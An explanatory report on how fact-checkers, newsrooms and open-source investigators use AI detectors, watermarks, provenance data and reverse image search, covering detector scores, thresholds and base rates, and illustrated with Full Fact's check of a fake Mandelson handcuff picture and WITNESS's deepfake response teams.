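# How open-source investigators and newsrooms use AI verification tools, and where they misplace trust

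## What do AI verification tools do, and what does a result mean?

AI verification tools are programs that help people work out whether an image, video or sound recording is authentic, and who made it, where and when. Fact-checkers use them to test public claims, and reporters use them before publishing material that a stranger has posted or sent in. Open-source investigators, who establish facts from publicly available material such as social media posts, maps and satellite images, use them too. Their practice is called OSINT, short for open-source intelligence. Here, "verifier" means anyone in these three groups.

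Much of a verifier's work is contextual verification, which means checking who posted the material first, whether the buildings and weather fit the claimed place and date, and whether other evidence agrees. None of this needs an AI detector. Image generators and voice cloning added another problem, because a model may have made what appears to be a recording. In January 2024, a clip spread in which the principal of Pikesville High School, near Baltimore, appeared to make racist and antisemitic remarks, and the principal received death threats. An employee had made the clip with AI voice cloning. The police called on two forensics experts and FBI consultants to establish its origins, according to the *Columbia Journalism Review* guide *What Journalists Should Know About Deepfake Detection in 2025* (2025). A local reporter on deadline rarely has such help, which is much of the appeal of a website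 that gives an answer in minutes.

### What each kind of tool examines

A detector is an AI classifier that estimates whether AI generated or altered a file. *Navigating the Challenges of AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild* (Konstantinidou, Papadopoulou and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes five approaches. Many detectors learn from large sets of pictures that their developers have labelled as authentic or generated. Some instead use reconstruction, which means they pass a picture through the encoding and decoding stage of an image generator and measure how much it changes, because this process reproduces generated pictures more accurately than photographs.

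A detector is most reliable on the kinds of fake in its training data. *Image and Video Detection*, the documentation for Hive's commercial service, describes one model for wholly generated images and another for deepfakes in the narrow sense, where one person's face is mapped onto another's. In the Reuters Institute's *Spotting the deepfakes in this year of elections*, shirin anlen and Raquel Vázquez Llorente of the human rights organisation WITNESS report on their tests of public detectors in February 2024. A tool for AI-generated images rated a screenshot of a face-swapped Vladimir Putin as likely real.

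Forensic filters return a map of the photograph instead of a score, highlighting areas whose noise or compression differs from their surroundings. The verifier has to interpret the map, because a bright patch may mark a pasted object or only a sharp edge. The filters are useful for finding small local edits. In 2008, for example, Iran's Revolutionary Guards released an edited photograph that showed four missiles launching, where the original showed three. *The Hydra Problem*, a blog post by the tool-maker ImageWhisperer, describes a smaller edit, such as a swapped number plate, that changes 50 by 50 pixels in a picture of 4,000 by 3,000. That is 0.02% of the area, so the edit has little effect on a score averaged over the whole image.

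Watermark checks look for a hidden signal that an AI company builds into its generators' output. Google's signal is called SynthID, and its public detector also covers material from partners including OpenAI, NVIDIA and Kakao, with Apple to follow, according to Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID*. Meta and TikTok offer separate checks for their own signals, according to the European Broadcasting Union's verification team (EBU, 2026). A detected signal is evidence that a participating company's tool made or edited the file. If the check finds no signal, the file may still be AI-generated, because another company's generator may have made it or heavy editing may have damaged the signal.

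Provenance data is signed information, attached to a file, about how the file was made and edited. The main standard is Content Credentials, from an industry coalition called C2PA. Each supporting camera or editing program adds an entry and signs it, so a change made outside that chain causes an error when software reads the record. The record can still be wrong, because credentials show whether the information is well formed and untampered, not whether it is "true" (C2PA, 2025). Microsoft's *Media Authenticity Methods in Practice* concludes that a conventional offline camera cannot supply high-confidence provenance, and that such devices need a secure area in the chip. Missing credentials mean little, since most files never had any and others lose them as they are passed along.

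Reverse image search compares a picture with copies already on the web. If a photograph captioned "last night" appears on a page from 2019, the caption is false, whatever result an AI detector gives. Finding no match is only weak evidence that the picture is new, because the search engine may never have indexed an earlier copy.

Many people now ask a chatbot to check a picture. Google's Gemini checks an uploaded picture for the SynthID watermark and then adds "its own reasoning", according to *How we’re bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app*. Users should keep these two parts of the reply separate, because the watermark check tests for a specific signal, while the reasoning is a general-purpose model's reading of the picture. Konstantinidou and colleagues turned such a model, Gemma 3, into a detector by making it answer only "AI" or "REAL". They cite evaluations in which models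 of this type grew less accurate as new generators appeared.

Claim-finding software scans speeches, broadcasts and posts for sentences that contain a checkable assertion, such as a statistic. It produces a list of sentences that a fact-checker might check, and a sentence's place on the list is not evidence that it is true or false.

### One image through a detector

Suppose a reporter receives a photograph of a burning building through a messaging app, which may already have compressed the file and removed its metadata. The reporter logs in to the DeepFake-o-meter, a free platform at the University at Buffalo, uploads the photograph, and selects one or more of the six image detectors (Ju, Sun and colleagues, 2024, *DeepFake-o-meter v2.0*). Each detector runs separately and returns its own number.

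The software has to shrink or crop the photograph before a model can process it. Konstantinidou and colleagues note that the typical input is a square of 224 by 224 pixels, while photographs online can run to several megapixels. Shrinking a picture of 4,000 by 3,000 pixels to that square keeps roughly one pixel in 240, and shrinking tends to erase the fine traces that generators leave. Cropping a square at full resolution preserves the traces but discards the rest of the scene. *Generalized Design Choices for Deepfake Detectors* (2025) combines the two methods, scoring several crops and the resized whole image and giving them equal weight.

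Users seldom learn which method a tool uses, though the method can decide the result. *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026) reports a test of one detector on pictures from an older generator, BigGAN. When the software resized the pictures first, a randomly chosen fake outscored a randomly chosen authentic picture about 91% of the time. At the original size, that fell to 53%, barely better than chance. Resizing helped here, contrary to the usual advice, so verifiers cannot assume that the largest available copy will always give the best answer.

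The model then reduces the picture to a single number, the logit, which can be any positive or negative value. A standard formula turns the logit *f* into a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*f*))

A logit of 0 gives a score of 0.5, and a logit of 2.2 gives 0.90. Hive, a commercial service, returns one score for "AI-generated" and one for "not AI-generated", which sum to 1, and estimates which generator made the picture. Its deepfake model scores each face separately and reports the highest score for the whole image, so one face in a crowd can determine the result.

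Finally, the tool compares its score with a threshold and reports "AI-generated" if the score is higher. Researchers usually set the threshold at 0.5. Hive recommends 0.9 for images and advises customers to adjust that to their own use. Finn's *How do I interpret model scores (%) for image, video and audio?*, written for Reality Defender, another detection company, gives three bands for images: authentic up to 45%, suspicious from 45% to 55%, and AI-generated above that. A photograph that scored 70% on both services would be "AI-generated" according to Reality Defender's bands but fall below Hive's recommended threshold. The two results may not conflict, because the scores are not on a common scale.

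### Why a score of 90% need not mean a 90% chance

Ju and colleagues explain that their platform's percentage score reflects how far a file shares characteristics with the real or fake examples in the detector's training set, and that users should not take it as a deterministic result. Google Cloud's *Interpret prediction results from image classification models* similarly defines a confidence score as how strongly the model associates a label with an item. Such a percentage looks like a probability, and vendors often encourage that reading. It also doesn't measure how much of the picture is artificial. The CJR guide points out that a reporter can learn very little from a result of "70 percent human" about which elements somebody altered, or whether the alteration matters.

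For a score of 90% to mean a 90% chance, nine in ten of the pictures that receive it would have to be fake. Yang, Goenawan and colleagues (2026), in *Your AI-Generated Image Detector Can Secretly Achieve SOTA Accuracy, If Calibrated*, show why this breaks down outside the laboratory. In theory a trained model's logit is the sum of two terms:

*f* = log (how typical the picture is of the training fakes ÷ how typical it is of the training photographs) + log (fakes ÷ photographs in the training set)

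Developers commonly train detectors on equal numbers of real and fake pictures, so even a perfect model's score of 90% means a 90% chance that a picture is fake only where half of all pictures are fake. A newsroom's inbox has some other mix. If one picture in ten there were fake, the same score would correspond to an even chance that the picture is fake.

The first term goes wrong when the fakes are new. Yang and colleagues found that detectors rely on superficial traces of the generators they were trained on. Fakes without those traces get low scores, so detectors usually err by passing a fake as real. The researchers correct this by shifting every logit by one constant, estimated from a small sample of the material being checked. This assumes that new fakes all deviate by about the same amount, which is plausible for pictures from one generator but much less so for pictures from dozens.

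Detection scores also change with the quality of the copy. *Quality-Aware Calibration for AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild* (2026) shows that both the average score and its spread change with image quality, for authentic and generated images. Copy quality affects audio scores in much the same way. When anlen and Vázquez Llorente uploaded a downloaded file of the faked robocall in President Biden's voice, the tool rated it 74% likely to be fake. They then played the call, recorded it again and uploaded the new recording, which the same tool rated "highly likely real".

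### False positives, false negatives and the base rate

A false positive is authentic material that a detector labels as AI-generated. A false negative is AI-generated or AI-altered material that a detector labels as authentic. How often a verifier sees each error depends partly on the base rate, which is the share of fakes among the items being checked. The table uses invented counts for 1,000 incoming pictures with a base rate of 10%.

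| | Label: "AI-generated" | Label: "authentic" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake | 80 | 20 (false negatives) | 100 |
| Authentic | 45 (false positives) | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

This detector wrongly flags only 5% of authentic pictures, but 45 of its 125 alarms are false. A false negative can lead a newsroom to publish a fake, and a false positive can lead an editor to discard genuine evidence.

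Raising the threshold reduces false positives but adds false negatives, so someone has to choose the balance. *Real-Anchored Complementary Evidence for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) set the false positive rate first. It scored 5,000 authentic images, ranked the scores from lowest to highest and put the threshold at the 4,751st score, so that about 5% lay above it. The false positive rate will stay near 5% on later photographs only if they resemble the original 5,000.

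The choice of threshold can greatly change how often a detector flags real photographs as fake. *LAION-Mobile* (von Stryk and Keuper, 2026) reports tests on real smartphone photographs. On the same photographs, the same model, UnivFD, wrongly flagged 0.2% with a threshold fitted to older fakes and 39.1% with one fitted to recent fakes. A vendor's claim of few false positives therefore means little unless the vendor also discloses the threshold and the pictures used in the test.

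### Where "AI-generated" begins

Counting errors requires classing every picture as either authentic or AI-generated, but the boundary is less firm than the table suggests. Keuper and Keuper (2025) write in *Deepfakes* that smartphones take more than 90% of today's photographs. A modern phone computes its picture from several exposures and sometimes several lenses, often with neural networks closely related to those in image generators. Keuper and Keuper argue that detection research has mostly relied on a circular definition in which "real" means "not fake". In a small trial, they photographed the same scenes with an iPhone 13 mini in good and in poor light. One detector correctly classified all the well-lit pictures but only half of the dim ones, which the phone's software processes more heavily.

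Processing of this kind usually sharpens edges and smooths noise, but it can also invent detail. *Addressing Image Authenticity When Cameras Use Generative AI* (Masud, Punnappurath and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Samsung and the University of Toronto, gives the example of a distant number plate under AI zoom, where the letters R and M come out as A and N, and an 8 looks like a B. An investigator tracing that car would have an unedited file, straight from the camera, that shows the wrong number. The researchers propose that phones store an extra 180 KB with each picture so that software could recover the unenhanced version. This would help only if manufacturers adopt it and the data survives sharing.

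Researchers and companies draw the line between real and AI-generated images in different places. Von Stryk and Keuper count a picture as real if a camera captured a physical scene, however the phone processed it afterwards, and as fake only if a generative model synthesised its content. Hive's image model tests whether the input is "entirely AI-generated". Google Photos labels a default shot from a Pixel 10 phone "Media captured with a camera" and reserves "Edited with AI tools" for generative edits that create new pixels. A third label, "May have been edited by AI tools", covers apps whose records don't establish whether AI tools were used. If someone used an AI tool to erase a passer-by from a holiday photograph, Google Photos would mark it as an AI edit, but the picture would not be "entirely" generated, and von Stryk and Keuper's definition does not clearly settle whether it is real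 or fake.

Platforms and regulators have run into the same difficulty. In May 2024 Meta began labelling posts "Made with AI", and photographers soon found the label on their own pictures. Tests cited in Engadget's *Meta changes its labels for AI-generated images after complaints from photographers* found that a generative edit to a "tiny speck" in Photoshop was enough to trigger it. Meta changed the wording to "AI info", which covers content made or edited with AI tools, according to Partnership on AI's *How Meta updated its approach to direct disclosure based on user feedback*. The broader label is less likely to be wrong, but it gives readers less information.

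The EU's AI Act has required labels on deepfakes and certain AI-generated texts since 2 August 2026. *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (European Commission, 2026) presents the voluntary code that accompanies this requirement. In the code's second draft, the Commission removed a taxonomy that separated AI-generated from AI-assisted content.

### Authentic files and true claims

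"No sign of AI found" is a weaker claim than "authentic". A detector can miss a fake because the generator is new, the edit is small or the copy is poor. In May 2023, a fake picture of an explosion at the Pentagon went viral and briefly moved the stock market. Detectors identified it as AI-generated, but when anlen and Vázquez Llorente cropped and enlarged part of it, the result changed to "real". A correct "not AI" result can also mislead, because images can be forged without generative AI, as the Iranian missile photograph was in 2008.

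When platforms label only synthetic material, people tend to assume that everything unlabelled is free of AI. *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust* (Lynch and Hanna, 2025) gives this as Google's reason for no longer dividing media into "AI" and "not AI". Google now aims to separate media with verifiable proof of how it was made from media without such proof, which may still be genuine.

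Even an authentic file can support a false claim. Writing for the Reuters Institute, anlen and Vázquez Llorente say that, audio aside, most misleading footage online is either real material with the wrong date, time or place, or pictures altered with ordinary editing software. People also stage scenes for the camera. A genuine video of an explosion in one city, captioned as an attack on another, should pass a detector and a watermark check. Provenance data might expose it, if the file still carries a signed capture date. A generated file can also accompany a true claim, such as a reconstruction of a crash that did take place.

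Some services build this distinction into their design. TrueMedia's *How It Works*, from a project at Georgetown University, describes an "authenticity check" for images and audio and a separate "veracity check" for text. EBU (2025), a report with the European research project vera.ai, treats detection and authentication as aids within a wider process of checking whether information is correct. For the captioned explosion, that process means finding the first upload, matching the skyline to a map and looking for other footage from the same night.

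## How do fact-checkers and newsrooms use these tools?

Fact-checkers use AI most in the early stages of a check, to find claims worth examining and to search for earlier copies of a picture. Fewer count a detector among their main tools, and almost all say a person must make the final judgement. Most of the evidence comes from interviews, so it shows how people describe their work but not how often they work that way.

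### Who uses AI tools, and for which tasks?

*Mapping AI uses and perceptions in fact-checking organisations in Mediterranean Europe* (Cuartielles, 2026) lists the tools that individual organisations use at each stage of their work. Between May and July 2024, Cuartielles and a colleague interviewed 20 people at 19 accredited organisations in France, Italy, Spain, Portugal and Greece. More than half of the organisations had six fact-checkers or fewer, and only Maldita.es in Spain had more than 11. All 19 had used AI tools to some extent, most often to gather material and monitor social media. The second most common use was in writing and editing, mainly for transcription and translation. Few organisations used AI to distribute finished checks.

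Each organisation named its main tools. Eight named Google Lens, a reverse image search, and eight named InVID, a browser plug-in that extracts still frames from a video so the user can search for each one. Five named Hive, the commercial detector, and two of those five also named Hugging Face, a website where many developers publish their models. These numbers understate the use of detectors, because InVID's developers have been adding tools to detect deepfakes and synthetic audio since 2021.

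Six of the other organisations told Cuartielles that Hive and Hugging Face were unreliable for spotting synthetic images, and none of the six had either on its list. Infoveritas, a Spanish organisation that did use both, said its team felt confident with them and found them intuitive. The interviews don't show who was right, because nobody tested the tools and "Hugging Face" could refer to any of many models. Some of these opinions may also be out of date. In *TRIED*, anlen and Wojciak (2025) report from their work at WITNESS that some fact-checkers drop a tool they find unhelpful and don't return to it, even though its developers may have improved it since.

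Language models mostly help with background reading and editing. At FactReview in Greece, staff used ChatGPT to summarise short texts, Claude Opus for longer documents and Gemini for the longest, before they began verifying anything. Fact-checkers at the Portuguese newspaper *Público* asked chatbots to shorten headlines. The choice of tools was similar across the five countries. Cuartielles points to an explanation in *Outsourcing, Augmenting, or Complicating*, a study of Nordic fact-checkers by Dierickx, Sirén-Heikel and Lindén. People who work to tight deadlines have little time to try anything new, according to the study.

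A year later, Bozkurt, Mosleh and Margetts (2026) covered a much wider area in *Fact-Checkers Navigating Generative AI*, interviewing 29 fact-checkers from organisations that operate in 41 countries between May and September 2025. Some participants typed questions into a chatbot. Others worked for organisations that had built their own systems or had opened a fact-checking chatbot to the public. The team's second paper, *Fact-checking at a crossroads* (2026), draws on the same interviews, so its agreement with the first is not independent support. Participants described using AI to transcribe and summarise, to gather evidence and to find claims that somebody had already checked.

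Fact-checkers' use of generative AI seems to have changed quickly. For *The Impact and Opportunities of Generative AI in Fact-Checking*, Wolfe and Mitra (2024) interviewed 38 people at 29 organisations on six continents, and much of what they recorded concerned uses that fact-checkers envisioned, such as quality control in editing. By 2025, some organisations were already running public chatbots built on language models.

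The amount of AI-generated material has grown as well. In mid-2024, Cuartielles's interviewees described AI-generated falsehoods as manageable and had seen no substantial wave of them. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, suspected AI involvement in four of the checks it published in November 2024 and in at least 27 by October 2025, according to Gulf Today's *AI deepfakes raise serious concerns for UK democracy* (2026). A year later, Full Fact's *What's the harm?* (2026) put AI-generated false content at nearly a quarter of everything the charity checks. That figure is not a reliable base rate for a newsroom's own inbox, because Full Fact's staff choose what to check and have reason to pick items that already look doubtful.

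For *Implications of deepfake technology for journalistic practice*, Bendahan Bitton, Ötting and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 journalists and media experts about general newsrooms, where verification is one task among many. They found that deepfakes affect staffing and the skills journalists need, and prompt organisations to write new guidelines. They put much of their emphasis on strengthening traditional fact-checking skills.

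### What do interviews leave out?

Interviews are useful for learning which tools people know about, what they want from them and why they gave some up, but they are a poor way to measure use. Cuartielles asked each organisation to nominate a representative, often a director or an editor. At Ellinika Hoaxes in Greece and Les Surligneurs in France, individual fact-checkers experimented with tools on their own, so a representative might not know about everything colleagues tried.

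People also use AI without recognising it. Several organisations in the same study ran automated WhatsApp channels but did not regard them as AI. Denis Teyssou of the news agency AFP, which developed InVID, said the plug-in's frame extractor had run on a neural network from the start, when users were unaware of it. A survey question such as "Do you use AI?" will therefore miss some users, and the error may differ between organisations.

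For the later interviews, Bozkurt and colleagues accepted only people who already used generative AI at work and whose employer had signed the code of the International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN), the profession's main standards body. They conducted every interview in English. The results therefore show how practice varies among users, but not what proportion of fact-checkers use these tools. They may also miss the experience of people who work mostly in languages that the tools handle badly.

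Reports of these tools' benefits usually come from the organisations that use them. Newtral, a Spanish fact-checker, told Cuartielles that AI monitoring had cut the time it spent finding factual claims by about 72%. That estimate may well be accurate, but it doesn't measure how many important claims the software missed.

Over-reliance is even harder to study through interviews. Fact-checkers wouldn't accept a detector's result if they knew it was wrong, so interviewees often can't report their most serious mistakes. One participant in *Fact-checking at a crossroads* said that "AI alone should not decide what is true or false". This is good evidence of what the profession believes, but weaker evidence of what fact-checkers do when a detector returns 97% ten minutes before publication. To find out, researchers would need to watch them at work, examine the tools' logs, or run experiments with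 known answers.

### How does a suspicious post become a published verdict?

The steps below follow the usual order for checking a picture or video, but fact-checkers skip, repeat or reorder them as the case requires.

Fact-checkers first choose what to check. Each morning, Full Fact's team looks through the media, social media and Hansard, the official record of the British parliament, according to its *Five lessons from our fact checking in 2025*. At Newtral, a program called ClaimHunter finds factual claims that politicians make on X and sends them to the team, and another program recognises claims that resemble ones already checked. Newtral, Maldita.es, EFE Verifica and AFP run WhatsApp chatbots that compare readers' messages with published checks. The Maldita.es chatbot also groups similar questions so that staff can see which rumours are spreading. Some fact-checkers told Bozkurt and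 colleagues that they watch Community Notes, the short corrections that users attach to posts on X, for early leads.

Staff decide which of these items deserve investigation, but software influences that decision because people can only choose from what they see. If a program overlooks a claim in a regional dialect, no editor gets to consider it. Juneja and Mitra found in 2022 that monitoring social media takes up more of fact-checkers' resources than any other task, and Cuartielles suggests that this is why AI is so common at this stage.

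Next, the fact-checker tries to find the first post. Search engines and social media monitors can turn up copies, but the earliest copy they find may not be the original, so someone has to examine the account and judge whether its owner could have recorded the scene. AFP, EFE Verifica and Open.online told Cuartielles that generative AI makes this harder because it lets people produce many variations of the same content across several formats. AFP listed CrowdTangle, Meta's tool for following public posts, among its tools for this job, but Meta later discontinued it.

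Fact-checkers often run a reverse image search at the same time. For a video, they extract still frames and search for each one. Fernando Costa of *Público* values reverse image search for places that a journalist in Portugal can't visit, such as the scene of an old photograph from Australia. Fact-checkers often try several search engines because none has indexed every picture. The software returns possible matches, and the fact-checker decides whether a match shows the same scene and whether the date on the page is believable.

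If the material appears to be new, the fact-checker compares it with footage known to be authentic. Much of this involves patiently checking clothes, vehicles, signs and buildings by eye, but software helps with some comparisons. Spain's public broadcaster, RTVE, used the face-search service PimEyes, while Open.online in Italy valued Imagetwin, which finds microscope images copied from other research. A person still has to decide whether a difference matters, since a different tie could mean that the footage is fake or that it was filmed on another day.

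The organisations that use detectors treat the score as one more piece of evidence. Newtral and RTVE both named Hive among their main tools, but told Cuartielles that their fact-checkers alone are responsible for establishing whether something is disinformation. In practice, fact-checkers choose the detector, decide whether the file is good enough to test and can disregard the result. This gives them a good deal of control, but it also lets them try one detector after another until one confirms a suspicion.

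A detector's score is also awkward to publish. Many fact-checkers rate claims on a fixed scale, with labels such as "false" or "misleading", and a percentage doesn't correspond to any of them. Pablo Hernández of Maldita.es said, "We cannot say that something is 80% or 90% false." His organisation prefers to explain how somebody may have used AI in a particular piece of disinformation.

When the team can't settle the question, it asks someone outside, such as the person in the picture, the police, a witness or a forensic specialist. The team needs to check these answers too, because a politician may have a reason to call a real recording fake, and a specialist may know the software but not the language.

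Finally, someone writes the verdict, and an editor approves it. AI has a small role here. After finishing a check by conventional means, staff at Check4Facts in Greece run the text through a machine-learning tool that reviews the sources and sometimes suggests others the team had not considered. Some organisations also have internal rules that limit what staff may leave to AI. The most important choice at this stage is how certain the wording should be, and which part of the claim that certainty applies to.

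### How did Full Fact check the picture of Peter Mandelson in handcuffs?

A British case shows how several of these steps fit together. On 23 February 2026, the Metropolitan Police arrested the politician Lord Peter Mandelson on suspicion of misconduct in public office, and later released him on bail pending further investigation. A picture then spread on Facebook that appeared to show uniformed officers leading him down a corridor in handcuffs. The picture was believable because the arrest was real. Full Fact's *Fake image of Mandelson in handcuffs shared online* (2026), published on 27 February, called it fake.

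The check relies on four main pieces of evidence. None of them would have been enough for the whole verdict.

| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The Metropolitan Police said that it had not released the picture | It is not an official photograph | Somebody else could have taken it |
| In real footage of the arrest, the officers wear plain clothes, while those in the picture wear uniform | It does not show the moment that the cameras filmed | It could show a later moment, inside a police station |
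| The jacket sleeves and the shirt differ from those in real footage, and Mandelson came home in the jacket he had left in | It is very unlikely to show any part of that day | Who made it, and with what |
| A reverse image search returned the notice "Made with Google AI" | Somebody used one of Google's tools to create or edit it | Whether the tool produced the whole scene or altered a real photograph |

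The most useful detail may be that Mandelson returned home in the same jacket. Footage from outside the house could not show what happened in custody, but the jacket makes it much less likely that he changed his clothes there, as a defender of the picture might have argued. Nobody needed software to notice this, but somebody had to find both pieces of footage and look at them closely.

The notice from Google would have been weaker evidence alone, because it could also appear on a genuine photograph that somebody had brightened with a Google tool. The mismatched clothes rule out that explanation, but only the notice suggests how somebody made the picture.

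The wording of the verdict reflects this difference. Full Fact calls the picture "fake", but says only that it is "almost certainly an AI-creation". If the picture had come from a generator that leaves no signal, the first conclusion would still have held up, but the second would have had much less evidence behind it. Full Fact also quoted the police, who said the image "certainly appears to be fake". It had contacted Mandelson through his lawyers, and promised to update the article if they replied.

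The published article cites no detector score, though staff may have run a detector and left out the result. A score would have added little, because the clothes, the officers and the notice already supported the conclusion, and a low score should not have outweighed them.

This case was easier for Full Fact to check because cameras had filmed the real arrest, the police answered a press enquiry within days, and the company that owns the generator marks its output. A leaked recording of a private phone call may have none of these advantages. There may be no authentic recording to compare it with, and the only people who know what happened may refuse to comment or have a reason to lie.

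### What happens when a fact-checker sends a file to WITNESS?

For cases like that, a fact-checker can turn to the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, which WITNESS launched in March 2023. WITNESS's *Deepfake Rapid Response Force* explains that WITNESS set up the force because people on the front line lacked access to forensic specialists, and the available tools were often inaccurate and their results hard to interpret.

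The Deepfakes Rapid Response Force serves journalists, fact-checkers and human rights groups. Its *Expression of interest*, a recruitment form from around the end of 2023, invited people to join as contributors or forensic experts and explained that the Force takes on some of the most difficult cases. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, reported that the pilot drew on about 40 experts from research and business. They analysed dozens of suspicious clips, and the Force chose six high-impact cases about elections or human rights for deeper investigation. A newsroom with an ordinary viral picture is therefore unlikely to receive the same attention.

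The expert teams run their own detection tools on the file and interpret the output. According to anlen and Wojciak, WITNESS then explains the findings in terms a fact-checker can use, including limitations that may have affected the result. This explanation matters most when several tools disagree. The experts sometimes decline a case because the file's quality is too low for a reliable result. Their analysis of poor recordings from Nigeria, Uganda and Venezuela was inconclusive. When that happens, the fact-checker has to decide whether other evidence is strong enough to publish.

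Experts can also use methods that a public website doesn't offer. In 2025, a recording circulated in which the Bolivian businessman Marcelo Claure appeared to discuss his influence over the country's media. *Five Things 2025 Taught Us About AI Deception and Detection* (Wojciak and anlen, 2025) describes how one team generated an AI version of Claure's voice and compared it with the recording. In another case, a native Spanish-speaking linguist studied the rhythm and grammar of a supposed recording of Evo Morales, Bolivia's former president, and helped confirm that it was authentic.

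Fact-checkers often ask broader questions than a detector can answer. A leaked call from Georgia appeared to record Archimandrite Dorote Yurashvili, a cleric, withdrawing his support for protesters. Fact-checkers asked whether AI had generated the audio, whether the recording was authentic and whether the speaker was really Yurashvili. A detector addresses only the first question, so it would not expose a human impersonator. Voice comparison can help identify the speaker if experts have enough authentic speech from the person supposedly speaking.

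Specialists who are sent a file can't always settle the matter with better software, and sometimes return to contextual verification. *Five Real-World Failures Expose Need for Effective Detection of AI-Generated Media* (anlen, 2025) describes a picture of a badly wounded Ukrainian soldier on which detection tools gave conflicting results. The analysts traced related accounts and looked for images in a similar style.

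Wojciak and anlen report that experts who didn't know the language or local context of a recording had to rely solely on their tools, so they could not spot possible false positives or false negatives. In another case, a human rights group submitted extremely graphic footage, and some of the experts chose not to watch it. The tools' results happened to agree. A newsroom that receives such an analysis should ask whether any of the experts watched the material or understood the speech, because "experts confirmed" could otherwise mean little more than a set of scores from the tools.

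Most of these accounts come from WITNESS, which selects the cases it describes, so they are good evidence of how the Force works but can't show how often its conclusions are correct or how many requests it turns away. Its approach is spreading. In September 2026, WITNESS launched a first regional Force in Brazil, bringing together local fact-checkers and forensic experts before the October elections, according to WITNESS's *News and Events*. The fact-checking organisation Aos Fatos had earlier identified at least 50 TikTok videos with invented voters talking about two presidential candidates. A local team should understand Brazilian speech and politics better, though it will need the same specialist tools.

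### Who can afford these tools, and in which languages do they work?

Price is the most obvious obstacle. Some services charge per file and others require a subscription. anlen and Wojciak add that paid tools are not always reliable, and that free or cheap ones tend to become more expensive once they attract many users. This is a particular problem for small organisations that have already built their routines around one of these tools.

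A case from Mexico shows how access to better tools can affect verification. A viral picture appeared to show President Andrés Manuel López Obrador posing with the drug trafficker known as El Chapo. Journalists ran an original photograph and a manipulated version through several public detectors and got conflicting results, with one detector flagging the original as manipulated. The Force's teams had more advanced tools and reached a firm conclusion. anlen uses the case to argue that good detection is becoming a privilege. The example supports that claim, but one picture isn't enough to establish how much better the advanced tools usually are.

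Money also determines who can build tools. Of the 19 organisations in Cuartielles's study, seven had developed their own, all with engineers employed for that purpose, while the ten without such engineers had developed none. FactReview had engineers and began to build a chatbot, but suspended the project when funding ran out. An organisation that depends on outside products has to accept the threshold, interface and price the vendor chooses, and may not learn when they change.

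Training is similarly uneven. Some organisations attended courses from professional bodies such as the IFCN and the European Broadcasting Union, while six told Cuartielles that they had received no specific training and learned from one another. Verificat, in Catalonia, said that staff turnover had made it harder to build expertise. The French organisation Science Feedback complained that many sessions focused on how others misuse AI and said too little about how fact-checkers could use it well. Most of the organisations nevertheless felt prepared, largely because the tools were easy to operate, but being able to operate a tool doesn't mean knowing when to distrust its results.

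Some tools require technical knowledge that few reporters have. One fact-checker told WITNESS that people like them couldn't use a voice tool that required Python programming. Other tools need a fast, stable internet connection. anlen and Wojciak note that people may also hesitate to upload sensitive material if a service doesn't explain how long it keeps files. For that reason alone, an investigator with footage from a witness at risk may be unable to use a free online detector.

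Language affects audio detection most directly. In cases involving Khmer, Bolivian Spanish and Libyan Arabic dialects, experts working with the Force reported that their tools were less accurate because the training data lacked those languages. Wojciak and anlen see progress towards detectors that work equally well in any language, but whoever reviews the result still needs to understand the speech. Similar problems affect the chatbots that fact-checkers use for background research. One participant, whose organisation works in several parts of Africa, told Bozkurt and colleagues that social media platforms' AI often misinterprets questions because it comes from one part of the world but is used everywhere.

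Comparison tools also have a built-in bias towards public figures. They test a voice or a face against verified samples, so they work best for presidents and celebrities, who have hours of recordings online. The Force couldn't use this approach in a case about a local journalist in Venezuela because too little public material existed. Experts also found that popular deepfake detectors were trained largely on white faces and were more likely to label footage of people who weren't white as fake. In one video of a Ghanaian politician, darker skin and heavy compression together made the analysis harder.

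Better detectors would not remove all of these inequalities, because contextual verification also depends on resources and institutions. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026), a study of Sudan, reports that a crucial problem for the country's journalists and fact-checkers is that official sources are hard to reach and often unreliable. Full Fact could ask the Metropolitan Police about a photograph and print the reply, but a fact-checker in Sudan with a recording of a supposed military order may get no answer from the authorities, or one that can't be trusted. Deepfakes and rumours about them also reach Sudanese households by word of mouth, so even an accurate fact-check published online will miss many of the people who heard the claim.

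## How do open-source investigators use AI to find places, people and objects?

Open-source investigators often use footage, maps and satellite images to study events that a government denies or won't discuss. A fact-checker may have to leave claims about such events unresolved if the authorities don't answer. Investigators use AI mainly to suggest candidates, such as a town where somebody may have taken a photograph, a web page that may show the same face, or a dark circle that may be a bomb crater. A person then has to compare each candidate with other evidence, which is usually easier for places and craters than for faces.

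### How do open-source groups and visual investigation desks work?

Fact-checkers usually start with a claim, while open-source investigators more often start with an event and try to establish what happened and who was responsible. Malachy Browne, who co-founded the New York Times's visual investigations team, explains his method in the Reuters Institute's *New York Times’ Malachy Browne on the future of visual investigations*. He plots videos, photographs and people on Google Earth and combines the map with a chronology. After a recent strike in Iran, videos appeared on social media within about 30 minutes of each other. By locating them, Browne could confirm that the same wave of attacks had hit a school and the military facility beside it. That narrowed the list of likely attackers to those already bombing military sites in the area.

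This work takes time and people. Human Rights Watch's eight-person digital investigations team spent a week investigating an attack on a primary school in southern Iran, according to The Independent's *The small team taking on war criminals with a laptop* (2026). The team verified scores of videos and photographs of the aftermath, rescue work and funerals, and compared new satellite images with others from the past 25 years. It found that munitions had directly struck at least eight structures across the compound.

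*Compete, Collaborate, Investigate* (Belghith, Venkatagiri and Luther, 2022) is the best account of how such teams organise themselves, though it predates today's chatbots. It draws on interviews with 14 experienced investigators between October 2020 and January 2021. One described a colleague's "epic spreadsheet", which listed every video of an incident with its place and time. Another organisation used red-teaming, in which investigators attack their colleagues' analysis to find its weak points. Teams also brought in outsiders for short periods, and one investigation drew on 15 people, most of them part-time. The participants considered it essential to record each step, including what they did not know, so that others could follow their work.

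At least eight of the 14 participants said that newcomers concentrate too much on tools. One found tools less useful than manual work, because the interfaces they use to collect data from websites change so often that the results can be faulty. Gregory and French report from a 2019 meeting, in *How do we work together to detect AI-manipulated media?*, that experienced investigators also put little weight on software for judging authenticity and relied mainly on contextual verification.

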